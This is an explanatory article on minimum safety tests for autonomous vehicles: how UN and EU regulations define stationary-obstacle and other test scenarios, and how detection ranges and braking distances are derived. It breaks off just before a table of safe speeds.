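# Baseline safety tests for autonomous vehicles: stationary obstacles in clear conditions and other minimum requirements

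## What is tested, who tests it and what a baseline requirement is

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by computer, with no human watching the road. Governments, consumer organisations and the companies that build these vehicles test them in particular traffic situations and record the outcome. Many of the situations are hard, but some are so ordinary that a vehicle that fails in them should not be on the road, whatever else it can do.

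In the simplest case, a car is stopped in plain view in the lane ahead, on a straight, dry road in daylight. A second vehicle approaches it from behind in the same lane, with ample room to stop. A person who could not stop in time would not be given a driving licence. Testers use the term "scenario" for a described situation of this kind, including its road, actors, movements and conditions. They group scenarios into families, such as stationary obstacles.

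### Who answers for the stopped car

If the second vehicle never brakes, whether the failure is a person's or the machine's depends on what kind of automation was running. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, provides the usual vocabulary. It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human driver supervises it and does everything else. At Levels 3 to 5, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the entire driving task while it is active.

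The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 determines whether the driver or the system is responsible for responding to a stopped car. A Level 2 system can hold its lane and speed for hours, but the driver must still watch for objects and respond to them. From Level 3 upwards, the system does this, and SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of what an ADS does. Level 3 still requires a person who can take over on request. In one of the standard's examples, a traffic-jam system comes upon a crash scene and requests a takeover. The person need not be watching the road, so the ADS has to detect the scene, make the request, and keep driving for at least several seconds in the meantime.

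SAE International's definition of a system failure excludes momentary lapses in a Level 1 or 2 driver-assistance feature that result from the limits of its design. A Level 2 car that drives into a stopped car may therefore have been working normally. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when a crash is imminent, falls outside the automated levels because it intervenes only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

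The SAE levels have no legal force, and each manufacturer determines the level of its own product, but binding rules make much the same distinction between driver assistance and automated driving. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts international negotiations on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance and holds the driver responsible throughout. UNECE accepts that assistance systems cannot handle every situation. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, where the active system drives in place of the human. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, judged by the standard of a competent and careful human driver. National law determines who pays damages after a collision.

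The line between assisted and automated driving is less clear in practice than on paper. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. It also cites evidence that drivers feel less responsible when a system's name contains "auto" rather than "assist". UNECE is concerned that people supervise an assistance system less closely the better it works, and that monitoring equipment can check a driver's hands and eyes but not whether the driver is paying attention. A driver can therefore stop looking for a stopped car while still being fully responsible for avoiding it.

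### Where the system has to work, and what it has to do

Every ADS below Level 5 works only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light for which its manufacturer designed it. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, so it can legitimately exclude conditions the vehicle handles badly, such as snow.

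The manufacturer cannot so easily exclude stopped cars from the ODD. Almost any useful ODD includes dry, straight roads in daylight, and a stopped car can appear there without advance notice. An ADS designed to hand over to a human when it meets one would first have to detect it, which is the ability being tested. The manufacturer can, however, lower the vehicle's speed. Under Regulation 157, it declares a top speed for ideal conditions, and the speed allowed at any moment depends on the sensors' capability, the weather and the light. A vehicle with short-range sensors may therefore still be safe if it drives slowly enough.

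To stop for the car, the vehicle must detect it, decide to brake and then brake. Cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) must pick up the object, and software must recognise it. The relevant measure is the detection range, which the United Nations defines as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for wear in the sensors over the vehicle's life. A faint radar echo that the software discards therefore does not count towards the range.

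Next, the software has to determine whether the object matters and how to respond. SAE International describes a driverless vehicle that stops because something in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The sensors and brakes worked, and the vehicle needed a human only to judge the object. Finally, the brakes have to slow the vehicle in the remaining distance. A fault at any step can cause the same collision, so an engineer cannot tell what to repair just from knowing that the vehicle hit the car.

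### Who sets the tests

Vehicles can reach the market by two main legal routes. In one, type approval, which the EU uses, an authority must examine and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. For automated lane keeping, the manufacturer demonstrates compliance to a technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority, through an inspection of its safety documents and tests on a track and on public roads. EU law adopts UN vehicle regulations either as requirements for approval or as alternatives to the EU's own legislation (European Commission, 2025). A separate EU regulation for fully automated vehicles (EUR-Lex) covers vehicles that serve a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking.

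Under the US system of self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts after the vehicles go on sale, chiefly through investigations and recalls. NHTSA also collects incident reports, with separate categories for automated driving systems (ADS) and Level 2 driver assistance. The existing standards do not always fit vehicles without a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of 81 standards to determine how they apply to these vehicles and where manufacturers may have trouble demonstrating compliance.

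Under type approval, an official tester can test the vehicle with a stopped car in its path before any customer rides in it. Under self-certification, the federal authority may first examine the vehicle closely only after a collision, and until then the public depends largely on the developer's own tests.

New rules will narrow the gap in content, though not in procedure. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted identical requirements for ADS under two treaties. Parties to the 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of those countries starts its own national process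 to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it cannot. The 1958 version is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation stands unless more than a fifth of them do.

Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that these draft rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free of unreasonable risk in its operating conditions. A note from the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise finds no single bright-line measure of performance in the draft.

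That makes it harder to show that a vehicle has broken a specific rule, but avoiding a stopped car is still a requirement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that an ADS must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support this with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. It is difficult to see how a system that misses a stopped car in daylight could meet that standard.

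Consumer rating bodies and developers also set tests, but they have no power to approve a vehicle. Rating bodies, such as Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, test cars and publish the results for buyers. They cannot keep a car off the market, but a poor rating can hurt its sales. Developers run far more tests than anyone else and choose most of the scenarios themselves.

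### Three things called a benchmark

The word "benchmark" causes trouble in this field because people use it for a driving test, a consumer score and a dataset.

A driving test checks whether a whole vehicle, real or simulated, stops in time for the stopped car. It tests everything from the sensors to the brakes. A consumer score adds up points from tests like this, and the total is often converted into stars or a grade. The stopped car may be one of dozens of items in that score.

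A dataset benchmark tests perception software on recorded street scenes, without any driving. Researchers record the scenes, people mark the position of every car, cyclist and pedestrian, and the software then tries to find the same objects. KITTI, recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe, is a widely used example. The usual result is average precision, a figure that combines how many of the real objects the software found with how many of its detections were correct. It measures only the first step of the chain, and it counts objects equally even though some matter much more than others. Software that finds 98 of 100 cars gets the same credit for finding them whether the two it missed were parked in side streets or were the same stopped car, directly ahead, in two successive images. A high score is therefore a good sign for the software but weak evidence that a vehicle will stop.

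### What makes a requirement a minimum

A minimum requirement is a capability that a vehicle must have for approval or continued operation, however well it performs elsewhere. For example, in a rating with ten scenarios worth ten points each and a pass mark of 80, a vehicle that handles nine scenarios perfectly but hits a stopped car in the tenth scores 90 and passes. If stopping for the car is a minimum requirement, the same vehicle fails, no matter how many other scenarios it handles. When there are several minimum requirements, the vehicle must meet the threshold for each one.

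Under Regulation 157, a vehicle gets approval if it meets the requirements of all five technical chapters, which run from system safety to cybersecurity. Exceeding one requirement, such as data recording, does not make up for failing another, such as braking.

An accurate average can also hide a failure to meet a minimum requirement. A fleet might have fewer collisions per mile than human drivers and still hit stopped cars that any human would have avoided, because the overall rate counts all types of collision together.

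A target differs from a baseline requirement because a system may miss it and still comply. In Regulation 171, UNECE distinguishes the two by wording. It uses "the system shall" where it expects the system to comply always, including in every relevant test, and "shall aim to" where the system should generally succeed but circumstances may prevent it. It uses "shall be designed to" for matters that an assessor can check more easily in the design than in the performance.

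A minimum requirement applies only under stated conditions, such as the speed, the type of obstacle and the state of the road, and those conditions determine how demanding it is.

Driving tests for people have long included baseline requirements. In Great Britain, a candidate may make up to 15 ordinary driving faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure, according to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *Guide to assessment and marking* tells examiners to judge a fault as if the drive had been "perfect before and perfect after" it, and to ask whether that fault alone should fail the candidate.

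The guide also covers stationary vehicles. Passing too close to one when there was room to spare is an ordinary driving fault. Narrowly avoiding a collision with one when the road allowed a safe course is a serious fault, and the guide gives hitting one as its example of a dangerous fault. DVSA also expects candidates to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, which is close to requiring an automated vehicle to be able to stop within its detection range. Stopping and waiting when it is safe and reasonable to proceed is also a serious fault, so a candidate could not pass by braking unnecessarily.

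## The categories of test scenario

A test of whether a vehicle stops for a stopped car must specify how fast the vehicle approaches, where in the lane the car stands and how far away it first comes into view. Some combinations are easy to pass and others are physically impossible. Testers therefore describe a scenario at three levels of detail, and regulators mostly write requirements for whole families of scenarios.

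### From a description to a test

A functional scenario describes the situation in words. A logical scenario lists the parameters that can vary, such as speed, and gives a range for each. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, which fix one value for every parameter. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), an industry guideline, organises its scenario database by these levels and takes the parameter ranges from sources such as recorded traffic, accident databases and maps.

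The stopped car might look like this at each level:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A vehicle approaches a stopped vehicle in its lane, on a straight, dry road in daylight. |
| Logical | The approach speed is 40 to 100 km/h. The stopped vehicle is a car, van, lorry or motorcycle. It stands 0 to 1.5 m from the centre of the lane, at an angle of 0 to 45 degrees. The approaching vehicle carries a load of 0 to 450 kg. |
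| Concrete | The approach speed is 80 km/h. The stopped vehicle is a car, in the centre of the lane, at an angle of 0 degrees. The load is 150 kg. |

If the tester picks four values for each of the five parameters, a single family contains 4⁵ = 1,024 concrete scenarios. Running each one once, at 15 minutes a run, would take 32 eight-hour days. A sixth parameter with four values would raise the number of scenarios to 4,096.

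Developers can run most of these scenarios in simulation, but the UN and EU rules also require physical tests. Under UN Regulation 157, the type-approval authority may choose the test values and must record them so that others can repeat the test. The requirement covers every combination of values within the system's declared limits, including those that nobody tests on the track. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince the authority in an audit that the vehicle stays under safe control.

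### The main families

Regulation 157 and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, each set a minimum list of tests. Most of the test categories on the two lists involve other road users in or near the vehicle's lane.

In a lane-keeping test, the test vehicle has to hold its lane while the vehicle ahead swerves or another drives close alongside. In a following test, the vehicle ahead brakes to a stop at 6 m/s² or more. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the gap ahead, and a formula determines how sudden a cut-in the system must handle. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stopped car, so the system faces the running example with much less warning.

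The European Commission requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on a rural road to avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In turning and crossing scenarios, the vehicle must leave enough room for traffic that has priority. The calculation assumes that an approaching driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s².

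Both lists also include objects that a vehicle can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The vehicle fails if it responds with emergency braking harder than 5 m/s². Without this test, a vehicle that brakes for everything could pass the stationary-obstacle test.

System failures and departures from the ODD are harder to stage, since the trigger may lie inside the vehicle. Testers can induce a fault or bring the vehicle to the limits of its ODD. Under Regulation 157, the authority simulates a fault in at least one unit, but it is not allowed to test several faults at once. It also checks that the system asks the driver to take over when it should and stops the vehicle if the driver does not respond.

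| Family | UN Regulation 157, Annex 5 | EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Yes | Yes |
| Stationary obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| Following a vehicle that brakes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-in | Yes | Yes |
| Cut-out that reveals a stopped car | Yes | Yes |
| Crossing pedestrian | Yes, up to 60 km/h; above that, if the authority sees a need | Yes, with cyclists too |
| Object that is safe to drive over | Yes | Yes |
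| Lane change by the vehicle itself | If the system can change lanes | If the system can change lanes |
| Turning and crossing | No | Yes |
| Sensor field of view | Yes | No separate test |
| Parking | No | Yes |
| System failure | As an additional check | Through induced faults, with no test of its own |
| Leaving the ODD | As an additional check | At the limits of the ODD, with no test of its own |

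The EU list has to cover junctions, roundabouts and car parks because the vehicles it applies to may operate there, while Regulation 157 applies only to motorway-type roads. Under both, a category of scenario is left out if it lies outside the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), but the stopped-car scenario is almost always inside it.

The EU column is current, since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed only a diagram and a paragraph about suppliers and other partner organisations in Annex III. The Regulation 157 column follows the text of March 2023, and the Council of the EU listed that regulation among those the World Forum might modify in June 2026.

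The 2026 amendment added a separate annex for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Here the European Commission comes much closer to writing concrete scenarios. Testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and within a metre of the point where a downward ramp reaches a constant slope. The car has to stop, then continue once the path is clear. It must also avoid every collision with an obstacle or road user in its path ahead, and this requirement has none of the speed and timing limits that apply elsewhere. Such a strict rule is realistic because a car at parking speed can stop in a few metres.

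The European Commission also sorts scenarios from all these families into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Nominal scenarios are the foreseeable, uneventful situations of normal driving. Critical scenarios involve rare conditions or the limits of what the system can do, and failure scenarios begin with a broken component. The regulation's example of a nominal analysis includes "lead vehicle stopped", with "decelerate, stop" as the response. The same stopped car becomes a critical scenario if a low sun blinds the cameras, and a failure scenario if one of the cameras breaks. Because a stopped car in clear conditions is a nominal scenario under the EU scheme, it is hard for a manufacturer to excuse a collision with one as an edge case.

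### Where the families come from

Crash records are the most obvious source of test scenarios. According to *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), by the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM, NHTSA published about 50 functional scenarios in 2018. It derived them from the 2007 "pre-crash typology", an analysis of the situations that typically precede crashes in the United States. NHTSA did not set parameter values or test procedures for them, so a tester would still have to turn them into concrete scenarios.

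Crash records help ensure that the list includes scenarios that have caused real harm, but nearly all of that harm involved human drivers. Automated vehicles may fail where people rarely do, and the records won't show those failures until automated vehicles have crashed often enough. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association adds that public driving data consist mainly of images and trajectories. These often show that a vehicle failed to slow down, but not what its sensors got wrong.

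Experts can add situations that the data lack. In September 2024, DGITM brought together French ministries and technical organisations to think up functional scenarios from seven starting points:

- manoeuvres in driving-licence exams
- accident data
- conflicts at junctions
- pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users away from junctions
- secondary accidents, in which the response to one road user endangers another
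- situations that call for extra caution
- courtesy, such as slowing down to let someone merge

The participants produced scenarios that went beyond the existing lists. They put a vehicle stopped in the lane under accident data, and a vehicle ahead that changes lanes to avoid an obstacle under driving-licence exams. The category of secondary accidents is also relevant to the running example, because a vehicle that brakes late and hard for the stopped car may be hit from behind. DGITM acknowledges that it is difficult to document that expert lists represent real driving, especially the most severe situations.

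Behavioural competencies, also a product of expert judgement, are abilities that a vehicle should have, such as detecting and responding to stopped vehicles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, listed 47 in its 2017 safety report, 28 from NHTSA's recommendations and 19 of its own. These lists let outsiders see what a developer has considered, but they describe functions without specifying conditions such as speed. "Responds to stopped vehicles" could mean at 30 km/h or at 110 km/h. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, with a comment period running until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists system capabilities and behavioural competencies among the possible chapters.

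Japan's manufacturers start from physics. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association divides driving into perception, decision and operation, and asks what can disturb each of them:

- A perception disturbance keeps the sensors from registering a hazard correctly. The cause can lie outside the vehicle, as with glare or dirt, or in the vehicle itself, as when an uneven load tilts a sensor or a bicycle rack blocks it.
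- A traffic disturbance arises from the shape of the road, the vehicle's own manoeuvre and the positions and movements of others. Cut-ins are an example.
- A vehicle-dynamics disturbance makes the vehicle hard to control even though it has perceived the situation and decided correctly, for instance because of wind or a slippery surface.

Most of the families in the UN and EU lists are traffic disturbances. The Japanese scheme makes it easier to see what a test with a stopped car leaves out. A dry road and good light remove many, but not all, disturbances of perception and vehicle dynamics. The association's radar scenarios include weak signals caused by a vehicle's orientation and interference from nearby structures, both of which can occur on a sunny day. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, similarly groups critical scenarios by perception, traffic and vehicle control.

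The association argues that this method yields a finite and systematically comprehensive set of scenarios, whereas a list built from data is only as complete as the data. This is plausible for the broad categories, because cameras, radar and lidar each rely on known physical principles. It is less convincing for the detailed scenarios, because engineers have to think of every relevant disturbance and the parameter ranges still come from recorded traffic. The association also uses crash data from Germany, the United States and Japan to check its traffic scenarios for gaps.

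It also limits testing to events that are both foreseeable and preventable. Any accident in this group indicates that the system is not safe enough. When an event is foreseeable but not preventable, the goal is to reduce the harm. Manufacturers should learn from events that were preventable but unforeseeable, and insurance and other social safety nets should cover events that are neither. The stopped car in clear conditions clearly belongs in the first group.

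The Japanese association considers a uniform test inappropriate for a lorry whose cargo looks likely to fall. It regards the response to such early signs as a matter of competition between manufacturers. Once the cargo lies in the lane, it is a stationary obstacle and testing applies. France's DGITM, by contrast, wants scenarios in which the right response is to slow down and observe before there is any risk of collision. This is closer to Regulation 157, which requires a system to anticipate critical situations, but it is harder to turn into a pass mark than the Japanese position, since it is difficult to specify exactly how much a vehicle should slow down for cargo that may never fall.

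### Easy and impossible cases in the same family

Scenarios in the same family can differ greatly in difficulty, whichever method produced the family. In Regulation 157, the United Nations defines the "difficult" parameter range as the set of concrete scenarios that cause an imminent collision risk, where braking at less than 5 m/s² would not avoid the collision. In the "unavoidable collision" range, the vehicle cannot avoid the collision at all. One of the methods offered as guidance sets the threshold for this range at 7.6 m/s², which is very hard braking. The guidance applies these thresholds to cut-ins, cut-outs and braking vehicles, but the same calculation works for any stopped car.

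The deceleration that a vehicle needs is its speed squared, divided by twice the available distance. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the result depends on how far away the stopped car is when the vehicle begins to brake:

| Distance when braking begins | Deceleration needed | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 2.6 m/s² | Avoidable |
| 60 m | 6.4 m/s² | Difficult |
| 40 m | 9.6 m/s² | Unavoidable |

The boundaries are at about 77 m and 51 m. Any delay before braking uses up distance, so the car must come into view farther away than that. Speed matters more than distance. The impossible case becomes easy at 50 km/h, where a vehicle that begins to brake 40 m away needs to decelerate at only 2.4 m/s².

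On a straight road in daylight, the stopped car is visible from far more than 77 m. The test becomes difficult or impossible when a bend or another vehicle hides the car until late. The baseline version is therefore one of the easy cases, where it is physically possible for the vehicle to avoid a collision.

Authorities must include tests from both the difficult and the unavoidable ranges where a scenario has them. For a braking vehicle ahead, simulations with the method described above found no difficult or unavoidable cases. Testing unavoidable collisions lets the authority check that the system does not change its strategy unreasonably, for example by easing off the brakes because a crash is certain. The manufacturer may show this with documents instead of a test if the authority agrees.

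Authorities also decide how to classify difficulty. A second method in the guidance uses two computed scores to divide avoidable cases into easy, medium and difficult, so the same test can have different labels in different countries. You can therefore learn little about a vehicle from its pass rate alone. Avoiding the stopped car in ten runs out of twelve is an excellent result if the other two collisions were impossible to avoid, but an alarming one if those runs began with the car in plain view at 150 m.

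### The value and danger of a fixed list

If regulators publish a list of scenarios, manufacturers know what to prepare for and authorities can compare vehicles. DGITM sees a more specific use in checking compliance with EU rules, which oblige the manufacturer to consider all reasonably foreseeable scenarios. An authority cannot check all of these one by one, but it can check whether the manufacturer has considered those on the list. If a design does not account for a listed scenario that can occur in the vehicle's ODD, the authority has good reason to suspect that the manufacturer has neglected others too.

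Everyone may come to treat the list as the definition of safety. A manufacturer whose vehicle had passed every listed test could then say that it had met the requirements and that any omission was the regulator's mistake. DGITM rejects this reading because it would make the regulator responsible for choosing the right scenarios, when the law puts that burden on the manufacturer. It adds that generating more scenarios does not solve the problem, because a generation method cannot verify that no scenario is missing, that the design includes a response to each, or that the responses are safe.

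It proposes dividing the work between the regulator and the manufacturer. The regulator lists representative families of scenarios at the functional or logical level. The manufacturer explains which of them fall outside its ODD and, for the rest, defines a "severity envelope" of the most extreme cases that the vehicle must handle. A vehicle that responds safely to those cases should also respond safely to milder ones. For the stopped car, the envelope might combine the highest permitted speed with the shortest distance at which the car can come into view. Testers could then pick concrete scenarios at random from the envelope.

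This would reduce the 1,024 combinations to a manageable number, but it assumes that a case that is easier for the brakes is also easier for the software. That is reasonable for speed and stopping distance but doubtful for recognition. A system that copes with a car straight ahead may fail to recognise a lorry standing at an angle and half in the lane, even at a lower speed. Random selection offers some protection, provided that the testers also draw from the cases that seem easy.

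The UN rules adopted in June 2026 rely less on a common list of scenarios because they centre on the manufacturer's safety case. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) says that the scenarios for confirmatory tests depend on the system's function, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. This prevents manufacturers from treating a passed checklist as proof of safety, but it makes results harder to compare, since two assessors could run the stopped-car test at different speeds, or one could run it only in simulation. The details are still under discussion. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out, in a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that some of the new requirements have no specific assessment provisions.

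## The stationary-obstacle test and the distances behind it

Paragraph 5.2.4 of Regulation 157 requires a lane-keeping system on a motorway to be able to stop completely behind any stationary vehicle, stationary road user or other blockage of its lane. It must be able to do this at every speed up to the maximum operational speed, which is the limit for the current conditions.

A vehicle that brakes hard but still hits the stopped car at 10 km/h has therefore failed. The United Nations is more lenient in the next paragraph, which covers cut-ins, braking vehicles and crossing pedestrians. There it accepts that a system may not avoid every collision outside the stated limits. In situations that neither paragraph covers, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver. Paragraph 5.2.4 contains no such comparison, so an assessor doesn't have to work out what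 a good driver would have done.

The system cannot rely on the person in the driver's seat to avoid the obstacle either. After requesting a takeover, it must normally give that person at least 10 seconds before it begins its own manoeuvre to stop the vehicle. At 130 km/h, the vehicle travels 361 m in 10 seconds, but the shortest detection range that the regulation allows at that speed is 150 m, which the vehicle covers in about four seconds.

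Swerving is a last resort. The system should aim not to swerve across a lane marking to avoid an obstacle that was within its detection range before the situation became urgent. It may still make an ordinary lane change in good time if it has that function and the next lane is free.

### Eight ways to block the lane

Paragraph 4.2 of Annex 5 lists eight variants that the authority must run or witness. The United Nations does not explain why it chose them, but the way sensors and software work suggests what each one can expose.

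| Variant | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|
| Stationary car | The system follows moving traffic well but ignores things that stand still. |
| Stationary motorcycle | It misses a narrow target, or treats the lane as free because most of its width is empty. |
| Stationary pedestrian | It misses a small target with a weak radar echo, or does not expect people on a motorway. |
| Pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, for vehicle speeds up to 60 km/h | It reacts only when the person is already in the lane. |
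| Blocked lane | It stops only for familiar kinds of object. |
| Target partly in the lane | It misjudges whether the object is in its path. |
| Several obstacles in a row, such as a motorcycle and then a car | It merges the two and brakes for the farther one. |
| Curved road | It places the obstacle in the wrong lane, or loses it at the edge of its field of view. |

The crossing pedestrian is the only target that moves. At 5 km/h, a person takes about 1.3 seconds to walk from the edge of a 3.5 m lane to the middle. A vehicle on course to hit that person at 60 km/h is only 21 m away when the person enters the lane. It needs 28 m to stop at 5 m/s², even if it brakes immediately, so it has to react earlier or brake much harder.

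The row of obstacles is harder than it looks. A system that detects only the car may plan to stop 3 m behind it, but a motorcycle can fit in that gap. The larger vehicle's radar echo can also mask the smaller one's.

The blocked-lane test is useful because software cannot pass it just by recognising cars and people. It is also the least standardised variant, because Annex 5 describes the car, motorcycle and pedestrian targets in some detail but has no equivalent description of the blockage. One authority might use a row of large barriers and another a few traffic cones, so a pass would not mean the same thing in both countries.

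The tests must show that the system can stop at speeds up to the highest one that the manufacturer has declared.

A separate field-of-view test measures how far away the system detects a target. Testers place motorcycles and pedestrians in the vehicle's own lane and at the outer edges of the lanes beside it. The manufacturer's declared range therefore has to hold for small targets, so a system that recognises a lorry at 250 m but a pedestrian only at 110 m has a usable range of 110 m.

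These provisions come from the version of the regulation that raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping from 60 to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2022). Two later amendments deal with other matters. The first concerns electromagnetic interference (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2024), and the second concerns lane changes and the system's status after an engine start (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, 2025).

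A third proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), could matter more because Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane-keeping systems already approved under the new UN regulation for automated driving systems. The eight variants and the table of distances would not bind a manufacturer that took the newer route. The World Forum's working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal forward for a vote in June 2026.

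### Where the distances come from

A vehicle can stop in time only if it recognises the obstacle far enough away. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed in metres per second, t is the delay before the brakes take effect and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance that the vehicle covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the braking distance.

Paragraph 7.1.1 of the United Nations regulation sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed. It states that the values for speeds above 60 km/h assume a deceleration of 5 m/s², but it doesn't specify the delay before braking. A half-second delay fits these values well. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the vehicle travels 18.1 m during the delay and 130.4 m while braking, for a total of 148.5 m, close to the required 150 m.

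| Top speed | Calculated distance (0.5 s, 5 m/s²) | Minimum range in the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36.1 m | 46 m |
| 70 km/h | 47.5 m | 50 m |
| 80 km/h | 60.5 m | 60 m |
| 90 km/h | 75.0 m | 75 m |
| 100 km/h | 91.0 m | 90 m |
| 110 km/h | 108.6 m | 110 m |
| 120 km/h | 127.8 m | 130 m |
| 130 km/h | 148.5 m | 150 m |

From 70 km/h upwards, every value in the regulation equals the calculated distance rounded to the nearest 5 m. Only a delay between about 0.50 and 0.55 seconds reproduces all seven values, so the half second is a fairly safe inference. It probably represents the time the brakes need to build up force. It should not include recognition, which the definition of detection range already covers.

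The 60 km/h row requires 46 m, which is 10 m more than the formula gives. It is probably left over from the original regulation, which only covered speeds up to 60 km/h. The distance would fit either a gentler deceleration of about 3.7 m/s² with the same half-second delay, or 5 m/s² with a delay of about 1.1 seconds.

Two pieces of evidence make 3.7 m/s² the likelier explanation. The same figure appears elsewhere in Regulation 157, as the hardest braking that a system should aim to impose on a driver behind it when it changes lanes to reach a safe stopping place. The second piece of evidence comes from the early negotiations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Safety Distances and Object Classifications for ACSF* (2015) records a discussion of a German paper on automatic steering, in which the suppliers' association CLEPA called a distance of 176 m very challenging for the systems. Ignoring the delay, a vehicle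 braking from 130 km/h at 3.7 m/s² needs 176 m to stop. The match could be a coincidence, particularly since the German paper dealt with road users all around the vehicle and not only ahead of it.

At motorway speed, the assumed deceleration has a large effect on the sensor range a vehicle needs. If the negotiators had kept 3.7 m/s² and a half-second delay when they raised the limit, a vehicle at 130 km/h would need a range of 194 m. The rule's 5 m/s² cuts this by 44 m, to 150 m. The shorter range is much easier for the sensors, but the harder braking puts more demand on the brakes and tyres.

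In February 2021, while the increase to 130 km/h was under negotiation, France's representative supported the work but pointed out that the drafting group had not discussed decelerations or tyre performance, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). Owners replace tyres, sometimes with winter tyres, and the new ones may grip differently from those on the approved vehicle. Switzerland opposed the increase, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it at that stage, though their recorded objections concerned traffic rules and the programme of work rather than stopping distances.

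### What a late detection costs

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h towards a stopped car that has been in plain view for several hundred metres, but the system recognises it only at 100 m. The vehicle travels 18 m during the half-second delay, which leaves 82 m for braking. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it hits the car at about 79 km/h. It would have to brake at about 8 m/s² to avoid the collision.

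| Distance at recognition | Impact speed at 5 m/s² | Deceleration needed to avoid impact |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | No impact | 4.9 m/s² |
| 125 m | 55 km/h | 6.1 m/s² |
| 100 m | 79 km/h | 8.0 m/s² |
| 75 m | 98 km/h | 11.4 m/s² |
| 50 m | 113 km/h | 20.4 m/s² |

The impact speeds are surprisingly high because constant braking removes the same amount of kinetic energy in every metre, and kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed. When the vehicle reaches the obstacle after braking for 82 m, it has lost 63% of its energy but only 39% of its speed. It would need another 48 m to stop.

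The system can brake harder than 5 m/s², and any such braking counts as an emergency manoeuvre. It must carry one out, with the full force of the brakes if necessary, when gentler braking would not prevent a collision. At 7.6 m/s², the vehicle needs 104 m to stop from 130 km/h, so a system that should have recognised the car at 150 m can be about 1.3 seconds late and still avoid it. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt allow roughly 8 to 10 m/s², so no brakes could stop the vehicle in time if the system recognised the car only at 75 m.

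The technical service has to verify that the system detects road users in the tests at the declared range or farther. If the manufacturer declared 150 m and the system detects the target at 105 m, the vehicle fails that check even though it stops in time, and the approving authority should not accept the result.

The label "unavoidable" is also easy to misuse when a system detects an obstacle late. A system that recognizes the stopped car at 100 m has to brake at slightly more than 7.6 m/s², the threshold for that label in one of the UN's guidance methods, even though the car was visible from much farther away. The label makes sense only if the distance is measured from the point where the obstacle comes into view. Otherwise, systems with worse perception would have more of their collisions counted as unavoidable.

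### Slowing down when the range shrinks

A system with a range of 150 m on a sunny day may have far less in fog. The United Nations also acknowledges that vehicles cannot always brake at 5 m/s², for example on slippery roads. The requirement to stop still applies, so the system must lower its maximum speed to suit its current range and braking, and the technical service must approve its method for doing so.

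The same formula gives the highest safe speed when solved for v:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a delay of half a second, the results are as follows. The slippery road in this example allows half the normal deceleration.

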